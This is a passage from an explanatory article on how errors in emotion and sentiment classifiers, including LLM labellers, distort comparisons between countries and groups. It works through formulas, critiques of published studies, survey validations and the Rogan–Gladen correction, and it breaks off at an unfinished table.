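| Sarcasm in Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The models did worst on Indian English in every test, even though they had trained on it. Careless labelling seems unlikely to explain this, although one person labelled nearly all the texts for each variety of English. When a second annotator relabelled 50 texts per variety, agreement on sentiment was slightly higher for Indian English (a kappa of 0.65) than for Australian English (0.61).

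Srirag and colleagues attribute many of the errors to dialect. They found 97 dialect features in 90 misclassified Indian texts but only 9 in 70 misclassified Australian texts. This comparison is incomplete because correctly classified Indian texts may contain just as many dialect features. Some of the Indian Reddit comments also mix English with other languages, which is a separate difficulty.

Most of the evidence on age concerns people mentioned in a text. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), an overview of the field, cites a 2018 study by Díaz and colleagues that found several sentiment tools treated words about old age as negative and words about youth as positive. Such tools might therefore rate a post about a grandmother's birthday as less happy than it is, whoever wrote it. The finding doesn't show whether classifiers make more errors on posts by older people.

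Scores for second-language writers are easy to misinterpret. *Using Sentiment Analysis to Investigate Peer Feedback* (2025) compared feedback that students wrote to one another in English. On a scale from −1 to 1, non-native speakers' feedback averaged 0.465 and native speakers' 0.413. Non-native speakers may have been kinder, or may have used simple words such as "good" and "nice", which sentiment tools recognize easily. Without reference labels, it's impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right.

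An experiment can avoid this problem by influencing the writers' mood. *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020) randomly assigned participants to a happy, neutral or sad mood and then measured the emotion in what they wrote. It found no evidence that being a native English speaker affected the results. But the measurements captured only a small part of the writers' happiness and sadness, so they could easily have missed a difference between native and non-native speakers. A larger experiment of this kind could show whether a classifier detects the same change in mood equally well in each group.

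## How do classifier errors distort comparisons between groups?

A classifier that detects anger better in one group's posts than in another's can give misleading counts even if it does well on average. Let p be a group's true rate of anger, TPR the classifier's true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. The observed rate q is then

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The first term is the share of posts that the classifier correctly labels as angry, and the second is the share that it wrongly labels as angry. With the rates used earlier (a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10), a group with 10% angry posts has an observed rate of 0.07 + 0.09, or 16%.

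### Equal errors shrink a difference

If the error rates are the same in groups A and B, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>B</sub> = (TPR − FPR) × (p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>)

Suppose 20% of group A's posts are angry and 10% of group B's. The observed rates are 22% and 16%, so the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6, and group A's rate appears 38% higher than group B's instead of twice as high. False positives distort the ratio. Without them, the observed rates would be 14% and 7%, which are too low but still in the correct ratio.

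At these error rates, every group's observed rate moves towards 25%, the true rate at which missed posts and false positives cancel out. In general, that rate is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). Researchers can shift it by adjusting the threshold until the total for all posts is correct, but the groups' observed rates will still be too close together. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a competition in estimating category shares, warns that counting a classifier's labels becomes less accurate as new data differ more from the training data.

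Statisticians call TPR − FPR *Youden's J*, and it can vary widely between models. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open LLMs whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. On one set of questions, J was 0.09 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the best. At 0.09, a difference of 10 percentage points between groups would shrink to less than one. At 0, every group would have the same observed rate.

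Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, compared a classifier's labels with experts' labels for sentences from news articles and party manifestos. The labels covered 19 values, such as security and achievement. With suitable thresholds, the classifier's total number of labels was within 1% of the experts' total, but differences between documents from nine languages were only 58% as large as in the experts' labels.

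A different team had labelled the texts in each language, and the classifier was given all the texts in English. Some of the shrinkage may therefore have occurred because the classifier applied a single standard, while each of the nine teams had applied its own. But Yeste and Rosso reached the same conclusions when they compared each value's share of all labels, which removes differences in how readily the teams assigned labels.

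Differences between manifestos and news hardly shrank, because the classifier's error rates differed between the two. The more common a value was in manifestos relative to news, the more often the classifier wrongly detected it in manifestos. The classifier wrongly detected one value in 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lacked it, compared with 2.8% of such news sentences. These extra false positives happened to offset the shrinkage, but researchers can't count on that in other texts.

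### Unequal errors can invent or reverse a difference

If two groups have the same true rate p, any difference between their observed rates comes from error:

q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>B</sub> = (TPR<sub>A</sub> − TPR<sub>B</sub>) × p + (FPR<sub>A</sub> − FPR<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − p)

The table shows one comparison in which unequal errors invent a difference and another in which they reverse one.

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Observed rate |
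|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented difference, group A | 10% | 0.70 | 0.05 | 11.5% |
| Invented difference, group B | 10% | 0.70 | 0.12 | 17.8% |
| Reversed difference, group A | 20% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 14.0% |
| Reversed difference, group B | 15% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 18.8% |

In the first comparison, group B looks 55% angrier than group A, although anger is equally common in both. Real gaps in error rates can be much larger, as Dorn and colleagues found for anger in African American English.

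In the second comparison, group A is angrier but looks calmer, because the classifier misses half of its angry posts. A test on both groups together would barely reveal this problem. If the groups were equally large, the F1 score would be 0.65, which is respectable for an emotion classifier, and the estimated overall rate of anger would be 16.4%, close to the true rate of 17.5%.

Yeste and Rosso found a case in which a model reversed the difference between two groups of texts. Experts had labelled stimulation, the value of excitement and novelty, in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small LLM, detected it in 1.7% of manifesto sentences and 4.9% of news sentences. Their main classifier got the direction right but, with its threshold tuned for macro-F1, overstated the difference as 8.5 percentage points instead of 4.8.

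High accuracy in each group does not guarantee an accurate comparison either. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that an LLM with 95% accuracy can bias a result if its errors are related to the variables under study. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 posts, 100 of them angry. In the first group, the classifier misses 50 angry posts and makes no other mistakes. In the second, it finds all the angry posts but wrongly labels 50 others as angry. The classifier is 95% accurate in both groups, but the observed rates of anger are 5% and 15%.

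Unequal errors can also produce a false trend within one population. Smirnov and colleagues warn that emotion may seem to rise or fall online simply because men or women have started posting more.

### Rare emotions

When an emotion is rare, a classifier can miss only the few posts that express it, but it can wrongly label any of the many that don't. Every row of the table uses a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.10, and the emotion is twice as common in the second group as in the first.

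| True rates | Observed rates | Apparent increase | Wrong labels among marked posts, first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 10.6% and 11.2% | 6% | 93% |
| 10% and 20% | 16% and 22% | 38% | 56% |
| 30% and 60% | 28% and 46% | 64% | 25% |

Classifiers usually have a lower false positive rate for rare emotions, because they seldom predict them. But when an emotion is rare, even a small difference in this rate between groups can have a large effect on the comparison. Suppose 1% of posts in each of two groups express grief and the classifier finds 70% of them. If its false positive rate is 1% in one group and 2% in the other, the observed rates are 1.7% and 2.7%, and the second group seems to express grief 59% more often. A difference of the same size in the true positive rate (70% against 71%) would change the observed rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

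Tuning a classifier for a high F1 score can make false positives more common. F1 doesn't count the posts that a classifier correctly leaves unmarked, so marking more posts can raise the score for a rare emotion. Yeste and Rosso's classifier assigned 39% too few value labels at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 28% too many at the threshold that gave the best macro-F1.

### Why more posts do not help

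Collecting more posts doesn't remove the classifier's bias and can make a false difference look certain. Suppose that 10% of posts in two groups are angry and the TPR is 0.70 in both, but the FPR is 0.10 in one and 0.11 in the other. The observed rates are 16% and 16.9%. The table shows the 95% confidence interval that researchers would typically get for the difference, and how often the difference would be significant in a standard test.

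| Posts per group | Typical interval, percentage points | Chance of a "significant" difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.3 to 4.1 | 8% |
| 10,000 | −0.1 to 1.9 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 0.6 to 1.2 | over 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 to 1.0 | over 99% |

Ordinary confidence intervals account for chance in which posts the researchers collected, but not for the classifier's bias. If two groups express an emotion equally often but the classifier has a slightly higher false positive rate for one of them, the estimated difference between the groups will be biased away from its true value of zero. With 1,000 posts per group, the confidence interval is usually wide enough to include zero, but with a million it is so narrow that it excludes zero, and researchers would find a difference that doesn't exist.

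Yeste and Rosso averaged a classifier's calibrated probabilities instead of counting its labels and found 13 significant differences between manifestos and news. Five of these were not significant in the experts' labels.

Asking an LLM about the same post several times doesn't remove the bias either. Zhang and Martinez put each question to their models ten times. On the set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation ρ between repeated judgements of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The number of independent judgements that N repeated ones are worth is

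N<sub>eff</sub> = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten judgements were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A majority vote can correct occasional errors, but it won't help if an LLM mistakes a friendly insult for anger all ten times.

### When one emotion is mistaken for another

A single-label classifier that takes a sad post for an angry one distorts two totals, because it adds a post to anger and removes one from sadness. A *confusion matrix* records such errors. In this invented example, each row shows how the classifier labels posts with a given true emotion:

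| True emotion | Labelled anger | Labelled sadness | Labelled other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Sadness | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Other | 3% | 4% | 93% |

If m<sub>ij</sub> is the share of posts with true emotion i that get label j, the observed rate of emotion j is

q<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> × m<sub>ij</sub>

For a group with 10% angry, 20% sad and 70% other posts, the observed rate of anger is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.03, or 14.1%. The next table compares this group (A) with two others. Groups A and B have the same confusion matrix, but the classifier labels more of group C's sad posts as angry (35% instead of 20%) and fewer as sad (50% instead of 65%).

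| Group | True anger | True sadness | Observed anger | Observed sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 14.1% | 16.8% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 11.6% | 7.7% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 17.1% | 13.8% |

Group C appears to have more angry posts than sad ones, although it has twice as many sad posts as angry ones. Groups A and B have the same share of angry posts, and the classifier treats their posts in the same way, yet A appears 22% angrier because it has a larger share of sad posts, which the classifier tends to mistake for anger. For the same reason, the false positive rate for anger is 6.8% in A but 3.9% in B. Error rates measured in one group may therefore not apply to another, even if the classifier handles each emotion identically in both.

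Misclassified joy can have the same effect. In the GoEmotions test described earlier, the commercial model Jev labelled 15% of joyful comments as angry. At that rate, the error would add 6 percentage points to the share of posts labelled angry in a group where 40% of posts are joyful, but only 3 points in a group where 20% are, which could make the happier group look angrier.

A multi-label classifier can mark a sad post as both sad and angry, which raises the anger count without lowering the sadness count. Its false positive rate for anger still depends on what people write about in posts that aren't angry.

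### Errors in regression

Researchers often use *regression* to adjust a comparison for other differences between groups, such as age or topic. Regression estimates how an outcome varies with one predictor while holding the others constant. The classifier's label can be the outcome ("are posts from this country more often angry?") or a predictor ("do angry posts get more shares?").

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call the distortion from classifier errors *misclassification bias*. They show it with 448,000 news-site comments that people had labelled for toxicity. Google's Perspective classifier agreed with the human labels on 92% of comments and had an F1 of 0.79, better than most emotion classifiers. But it was more likely to wrongly label comments as toxic if they mentioned a racial or ethnic identity.

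This was enough to change the conclusions of two analyses. When toxicity was the outcome, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic under the classifier's labels, other things being equal, but the human labels showed no detectable relationship. When toxicity was a predictor of whether a comment mentioned identity, the classifier's labels hid a direct relationship between likes and mentions of identity.

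A regression with an emotion label as the outcome and group membership as the only predictor reproduces the difference between observed rates, with all the distortions described so far. When the label is a predictor, even errors unrelated to the outcome weaken its estimated effect. For example, at a TPR of 0.70, an FPR of 0.10 and a true rate of 10%, 44% of the posts marked as angry are actually angry, compared with 4% of the unmarked ones. If angry posts get 10 more shares than others on average, marked posts will get only about 4 more than unmarked ones.

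When a regression has more than one predictor, random classifier errors can create false effects. In a simple linear regression with one predictor, random errors only make the results cautious. Many researchers conclude that classifier errors always work this way, which TeBlunthuis and colleagues call a misconception.

For example, suppose 20% of posts are angry in country A and 10% in country B, and the country itself has no effect on sharing. If angry posts get 10 more shares than others, posts from country A get one more share on average. Adjusting for correct anger labels removes this difference. With the same number of posts from each country and the error rates above, adjusting for the classifier's labels removes only 29% of it. The remaining 0.7 shares per post appear in the regression as an effect of country A, although they are due to anger.

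Errors related to the outcome can distort results more. In one of TeBlunthuis and colleagues' simulations, a classifier with 74% accuracy missed more true cases and produced fewer false positives when the outcome was high, and the estimated effect had the opposite sign to the true one. If a classifier misses anger mainly in the most widely shared posts, perhaps because they are ironic, a study could wrongly conclude that anger makes people less likely to share a post.

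Researchers have rarely corrected for classifier errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers, more than half of them in communication journals. About 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only 19% stated that the classifier's mistakes could affect their measurements, and only one study corrected for them. The sample was not exhaustive and predates the widespread use of LLMs, so it doesn't show how common such corrections are now.

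### How often does the choice of LLM change the conclusion?

LLMs have made it easy to try many classifiers on the same texts. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), different LLMs generally make different kinds of errors, so the result of a regression depends on which one labelled the data. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. "Hacking" here means reaching a wrong conclusion through the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose.

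The team took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, including one with 26 emotion categories. It had 18 LLMs label the texts using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. About half of these comparisons grouped the texts by information that came with the dataset, such as the author's gender. The others grouped them by keyword or length, or at random.

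For each hypothesis, the team ran one regression with the human labels and others with the LLMs' labels, then checked whether the conclusions matched at the usual 5% significance level. The table gives the results for four of the models and for random labels. The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for cases where the regression with human labels found a significant difference and one for cases where it didn't.

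| Source of labels | Found a false difference | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The smallest models were hardly better than random labels by this measure. Even when a model found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by an average of 41% to 77%, depending on the model.

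Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a tiny change in an estimate can move it across the 5% significance threshold. Error rates rose to nearly 70% for results close to that threshold. When Baumann and colleagues compared the estimates directly, the LLM's estimate differed significantly from the human one in 58% to 66% of the cases with a wrong conclusion. In the rest, the two estimates may have been much the same.

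High accuracy offered surprisingly little protection against wrong conclusions. The risk tended to be lower when F1 was higher, and it typically exceeded 40% when F1 was below 0.5. But in one task, a combination of model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 had a risk of 50%. The F1 score gave common categories more weight, so a model could score well while classifying a rare category badly, which may explain some cases of high risk despite a high F1.

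The team also tried to use F1, the task, the model, the prompt style and how close the result was to the significance threshold to predict which analyses would go wrong. Together, these factors explained 15% of the variation, and F1 accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. A model's F1 is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular comparison is right.

A dishonest researcher could easily produce a false result by choosing which model and prompt to use. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. These figures depend on having dozens of combinations to choose from, including some very weak models, but even with only the seven best models, false differences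 were possible for 70% of hypotheses.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, argues that an LLM can disagree with human labels without being wrong, because the text or labelling rule may be ambiguous. Baumann and colleagues discarded texts on which annotators disagreed, but many of their tasks had only one annotator per text, so they could not find all the ambiguous ones. Ambiguity is probably an even greater problem for emotions, which readers often dispute. Even if ambiguity explains the disagreement, researchers would still get different answers about the same two groups depending on which model they used.

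The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. It is unclear how much this would help, since going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk for Llama 3.1 by only five percentage points.

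## Do published comparisons between countries and groups hold up?

Three studies of public crises, one from 2020 and two from 2026, compared emotions between countries, platforms or political groups. None reports the classifier's error rates for each group. Readers can still calculate how large a difference in error rates between groups would produce the published results, and in each study a fairly small or ordinary difference would be enough.

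### Emergency comments on Weibo and X

Guo, Fan and Guo (2026), in *Public Emotional and Thematic Responses to Major Emergencies on Social Media, 2024-2025*, asked how culture shapes the emotions people express after disasters. They collected 6,536 comments from Weibo and 19,813 from X, choosing five or six prominent emergencies a month and taking at most 600 comments on each. They fine-tuned XLM-R to assign nine labels, including sarcasm and a general "negative". The table shows each label's share of all labels on each platform.

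| Label | Weibo | X, as published | X, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 9.9% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Sadness | 8.4% | 9.1% | 8.4% |
| Positive | 17.5% | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| Worry | 0.3% | 15.3% | 14.1% |
| Sarcasm | 1.4% | 43.5% | 39.9% |
| General "negative" | 20.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The published percentages for X add up to 109% because the total used to calculate them omits the 1,913 labels for surprise. With the correct total, sadness is equally common on both platforms.

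Guo and colleagues conclude that users of X, whom they treat as individualists, criticize institutions with anger and sarcasm, while Weibo users share fear and worry. Their own table contradicts the claims about anger and worry, since anger is more than five times as common on Weibo as on X, and worry hardly occurs on Weibo.

The article reports an overall accuracy of 78% for the model. Two people also checked 300 comments, half from each platform. Guo and colleagues take the resulting kappa of 0.88 as confirmation that the model is precise, but by their own description it measures agreement between the two people, not the model's accuracy. The article doesn't report how often the model missed anger or wrongly detected it on either platform. The check was too small to measure this, since 150 comments from X would include only about three with an anger label.

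False positives are likely because the team weighted rare emotions more heavily in training, which inflates their scores, and then used thresholds of 0.10 to 0.30 instead of the usual 0.5. The model labeled nearly half of the X comments about deadly emergencies as sarcastic, which seems far too many.

Confusion between anger and sarcasm could explain the whole difference in anger between X and Weibo. If a fifth of the sarcasm labels on X should have been anger, correcting those 1,900 or so labels would raise anger on X from 1.7% to about 10%, the same as on Weibo. A false positive rate for anger about 8 percentage points higher on Weibo than on X would also explain the difference.

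The Weibo and X comments differ in more than culture. Typical words on Weibo are about rainstorms, while those on X are about wildfires in Portugal, a volcano in Indonesia and a gas explosion in Nairobi. The X keywords include "government" in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Indonesian, so X is a poor stand-in for Western individualism. Censorship could also explain why so few Weibo comments mock the authorities. The study provides reasonable evidence that the model labels the two collections differently, but weak evidence that culture explains the difference.

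### COVID-19 tweets from six countries

*Cross-Cultural Polarity and Emotion Detection Using Sentiment Analysis and Deep Learning* (Imran, Daudpota and colleagues, 2020) compared Norway with Sweden, Pakistan with India, and the United States with Canada during the first months of the pandemic. Its main collection contained 460,286 English tweets from March and April 2020, 73% of them American.

The classifier consisted of three recurrent networks. The first sorted tweets into positive and negative, the second divided the positive ones into joy and surprise, and the third divided the negative ones into sadness, anger and fear. There was no neutral label. If the first network misclassified an angry tweet as positive, the tweet could only be labelled joy or surprise.

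The team tested the first network by comparing its output with the emoticons in 16,784 tweets, and 76% matched. Those tweets are less than 4% of the collection, and the article reports only a combined result for all six countries. The test covers only positive and negative sentiment, so it doesn't measure errors in classifying joy, anger or sadness.

The article presents the emotions mainly as daily curves and correlations rather than as rates for each country. Joy was the most common positive emotion in both Norway and Sweden, and sadness and fear were the most common negative ones. The curves were highly correlated within the other two pairs of neighbours, but the correlation between Norway and Sweden was only about 0.5 for negative tweets and 0.4 for positive ones. Imran and colleagues suggest that Norway's lockdown and Sweden's lack of one explain the difference.

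Random noise is another explanation. If R is the share of the day-to-day variation in a country's curve that is real, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R<sub>A</sub> × R<sub>B</sub>)

If moods in Norway and Sweden had a true correlation of 0.9, but half of the variation in each curve was noise, the observed correlation would be 0.45. That much noise is plausible because the team had few tweets from either country.

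The high correlations are also hard to interpret. Positive and negative sentiment both fell in April as people tweeted less about the virus, so the curves partly reflect the number of tweets. The American and Canadian curves may match only because people in both countries tweeted about COVID-19 on the same days. People who tweet in English from Norway or Pakistan are also hardly typical of either country.

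### Vaccination in Democratic and Republican counties

In *Partisan and Geographic Variation in Emotional Responses to COVID-19 Vaccination*, Jaidka, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how emotions changed after the first American COVID-19 vaccination on December 14, 2020, and whether the change depended on a county's politics. They analyzed more than 18 million Twitter (now X) posts about COVID-19, written over seven months. They scored each post by the share of its words linked to each emotion in EmoLex, an English word list, rather than using a neural network.

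The team fitted one trend line to the scores before the vaccination and another to those after it, and measured the jump between them. Joy rose by 0.68, anger rose by 0.45, fear fell by 0.42, and sadness didn't change. The article gives a scale of 0 to 100 but a baseline of −0.96 for joy, so the unit is unclear, though the sizes of the changes can still be compared with each other.

Joy rose more in Democratic counties, and anger rose more in Republican ones. Both differences were statistically significant but small. The table applies the published estimates to a county that Joe Biden won by 30 percentage points and one that Donald Trump won by 30.

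| | Biden by 30 points | Trump by 30 points | Larger rise exceeds smaller by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in joy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Rise in anger | 0.46 | 0.48 | 6% |

If joy really rose equally in both counties, a word list that registered joy just 14% more strongly in the Democratic one would produce the published difference. For anger, 6% would be enough. Differences in vocabulary could easily cause gaps that large.

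To validate the list, Jaidka and colleagues used two transformers (a small emotion classifier and Llama 3.3) to label 28,075 of the posts. A statistical model estimated the accuracy of all three methods from how often they agreed. The word list's estimated accuracy was 0.67 to 0.71 for the four emotions. No people labelled these posts, and such estimates can be too high if the methods share errors. The main text gives no separate figures for Democratic and Republican counties.

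The study's advantage over the other two is that it compares each county with itself, so an error that stays the same before and after the vaccination cancels out. But the topic of conversation changed, which could have changed the error too. Use of the hashtag #covidvaccine rose more than fivefold, and a word list scores "shot" the same way whether it means a vaccination or a gunshot. The Electoral College also confirmed Biden's victory on December 14, which may have pleased Democratic counties more than the vaccine did. The team's tests with other dates suggest that only the fall in fear was clearly tied to the vaccination.

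The summary also states that joy rose more in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, but according to the results section, that difference was not statistically significant.

### Do the totals agree with surveys?

Researchers can check emotion totals from posts against surveys that ask a sample of the population how they feel, without labelling any posts. The totals have agreed well with surveys when researchers followed one population over time, but much less well when they compared places.

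*Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) compared 1.5 billion British tweets with a survey by the polling company YouGov, in which about 2,000 people a week reported whether they had felt sad, scared, happy and so on. The researchers measured emotions in the tweets with word lists and with a fine-tuned RoBERTa model. They preregistered their predictions for the later months before the data existed, so they could not have chosen a method because it happened to fit those data. The table shows the correlations between the weekly figures.

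| Survey answer | Method | Up to October 2020 | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Word list | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | Word list | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | RoBERTa | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | Word list | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Happy | RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Sadness held up well but fear did not, perhaps because the first period included the large spike at the start of the pandemic, which almost any method would have detected. Even surveys don't agree perfectly with each other. Garcia and colleagues found correlations of 0.53 and 0.66 between parallel weekly polls before the 2020 US election.

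Tweets track a survey of the whole population, which is surprising because Twitter users are not typical of that population. One possible reason is that users also write about other people's feelings. Tweets with words for sadness were 75% more likely than other tweets to refer to a third person. If this is the reason, the totals partly measure the feelings users notice around them.

*Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (2024) also compared estimates from social media with YouGov data, using versions of Llama 3 adapted to successive periods. The results varied strongly between emotions and were good for "frustrated", "bored" and "scared".

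The closest match between social media sentiment and self-reported mood comes from Austria. In *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022) collected 268,128 mood reports from readers of the newspaper Der Standard over 20 days in November 2020. The daily share of positive moods had a correlation of 0.93 with the sentiment of posts in the newspaper's forum, and day-to-day changes also matched well. With Austrian tweets, the correlation was 0.63. Shifting the tweets by a day raised it to 0.90, but that adjustment wasn't preregistered. The test was also short and covered only positive and negative mood.

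Comparisons of places have held up much worse. In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020) compared more than a billion tweets from 1,208 US counties with 1.7 million answers to a Gallup survey. Counties whose tweets scored as more positive on two popular word lists tended to have residents who were less satisfied with their lives (correlations of −0.21 and −0.27).

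A few common words caused much of the problem. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words counted using one word list. People used such words more in poorer counties, especially in the South, often to joke, flirt or sound friendly. Removing these three words changed that list's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Weighting the samples to match the population's age, gender, income and education hardly changed the overall pattern, so unrepresentative users were not the main cause.

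Models that learned from whole sentences did better, and one trained directly on county survey results reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. But that model partly measures prosperity. For instance, it learned that people in more satisfied counties mention taxes and mortgages more often. That pattern helps predict life satisfaction, but it isn't evidence that people there express more joy.

Modern classifiers have not solved the problem for countries. Iacus, Porro and Qi (2026), in *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being*, used an archive of about 10 billion tweets that fine-tuned LLMs had labelled for happiness, anxiety, religious belief and other topics. They combined related labels into one score and compared it with survey answers:

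| Topic | Countries | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental well-being | 30 | 0.25 | −0.08 to 0.58 |
| Religion | 30 | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.77 |
| Pain and poor health | 32 | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 |

The correlation for health fell to 0.23 when the team treated each year in each country as a separate observation. Iacus and colleagues point out that the surveys and the tweets measure somewhat different things, and that the classifier's errors may vary between languages. The study can't separate these explanations, but it does show that tweet scores can be consistent with one another without agreeing closely with a survey. The scores for happiness, life satisfaction, inner peace, depression and anxiety were almost perfectly consistent, yet the combined score was only weakly related to what people told interviewers.

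### Why changes are easier to measure than differences

If a classifier's error rates stay the same over time, the measured change within a group is the true change multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR). Equal error rates across groups shrink a difference between them by the same factor. The constant part of the error cancels out when measuring change within a group, even if the classifier makes more errors on one group than on another. In this example, the true share of angry posts rises from 10% to 20% in both groups, and the true positive rate is always 0.70.

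| | False positive rate | Observed before | Observed after | Observed rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.10 | 16.0% | 22.0% | 6.0 points |
| Group B | 0.15 | 20.5% | 26.0% | 5.5 points |

Group B looks angrier at both times, although the groups are equally angry. The measured rises in anger are almost the same, as they should be, but both are smaller than the true rise. Comparing changes therefore removes most of the false difference between the groups.

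Adding a constant to a series of emotion scores, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change its correlation with a survey. So a classifier could report twice as much sadness as there is and still track the ups and downs perfectly. Garcia and colleagues' results are good evidence that tweets can show when Britain became sadder, but they don't justify saying that Britain is sadder than Austria.

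When researchers compare counties, each county has its own constant error, and these errors can reverse the result if they are larger in unhappy places. Suppose 30% of posts are happy in a poor county and 35% in a rich one, and friendly uses of "lol" and "love" add 10 percentage points in the poor county only. The poor county then appears happier, at 40% to 35%. The error would not affect a study of changes within the poor county from month to month, because it would add the same 10 points each month.

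The cancellation fails if the mix of users changes. Before the rise in anger, groups A and B in the table have observed rates of 16% and 20.5%. If B's share of all posts grows from 10% to 30%, the observed total rises from 16.5% to 17.4%, although nobody has become angrier. Garcia and colleagues guarded against one such shift. Men wrote 64% of the tweets whose author's gender was known, so the team calculated the rates for women and men separately and averaged them:

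q = (q<sub>women</sub> + q<sub>men</sub>) / 2

With this formula, an influx of men no longer changes the total by itself. The correlations were similar without the rescaling, which suggests that the balance of women and men stayed fairly stable over the two years. Rescaling by gender doesn't correct for changes in age, dialect or topic. Slang also changes, so a classifier's error rates can drift even when the users stay the same.

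### A different measure can give a different answer

Even without classifier errors, a comparison can depend on how researchers add up the emotions. *Robust to Which Measure?* (2026), a post by the researcher Ryan Sangbaek Kim on the website Research Communities by Springer Nature, gives an example from 351,734 stories about relationships. Kim wanted to know whether more complex stories are also more emotional. Software had given every sentence a score v, positive for pleasant feelings and negative for unpleasant ones. There are several ways to turn the n sentence scores of a story into one number:

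- **Size of the net score:** |v<sub>1</sub> + … + v<sub>n</sub>| / n
- **Mean absolute score:** (|v<sub>1</sub>| + … + |v<sub>n</sub>|) / n
- **Root mean square:** √((v<sub>1</sub>² + … + v<sub>n</sub>²) / n)

Complexity had a correlation of −0.061 with emotion when emotion was measured by the net score, which lets positive and negative sentences cancel out, so complex stories seemed very slightly less emotional. The correlation was 0.186 with the mean absolute score and 0.220 with the root mean square, which don't allow this cancelling. The paper behind the post, published in *Acta Psychologica*, therefore concludes that complexity is weakly related to the strength of emotion but not to its net direction.

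An earlier analysis of the same stories, also described on Research Communities by Springer Nature, rated complexity and emotional intensity from 0 to 10 and found a correlation of 0.009 between them. With so many stories, that is more than five standard errors from zero, so the description is wrong to call it statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the correlation is far too small to matter. Even the strongest of these relationships accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

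Cancellation can reverse a comparison of groups too. Suppose each group writes two posts:

| | Post scores | Net score | Mean absolute score | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.8 and −0.6 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Group B | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Group B is more positive overall, but group A expresses much stronger feelings. A study that measured "emotionality" by net score alone would wrongly rank group B as more emotional.

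Counts of labels have a similar weakness. In Guo and colleagues' data, sadness makes up 8.4% of the labels on both Weibo and X, but the model assigned more labels per comment on X. If it labelled every comment collected, it labelled 7.1% of Weibo comments and 10.0% of X comments as sad. A researcher who wants to know where sad comments are more common needs these percentages of comments, because the percentage of labels only measures sadness as a share of all the reactions.

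## How can a comparison be corrected for classifier errors?

Researchers can correct much of the distortion from classifier errors if they have people label some posts from each group. They can use these hand labels to estimate the classifier's error rates or to adjust its totals directly.

### Working back from the error rates

Solving the formula for the observed rate q for the true rate p gives

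p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) presented for medical tests. Subtracting the FPR removes the posts that the classifier would mark as angry even if none were, and dividing by TPR − FPR undoes the shrinkage.

Suppose again that 10% of posts are angry in both group A and group B. The TPR is 0.70 in both groups, but the FPR is 0.05 in A and 0.12 in B.

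| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
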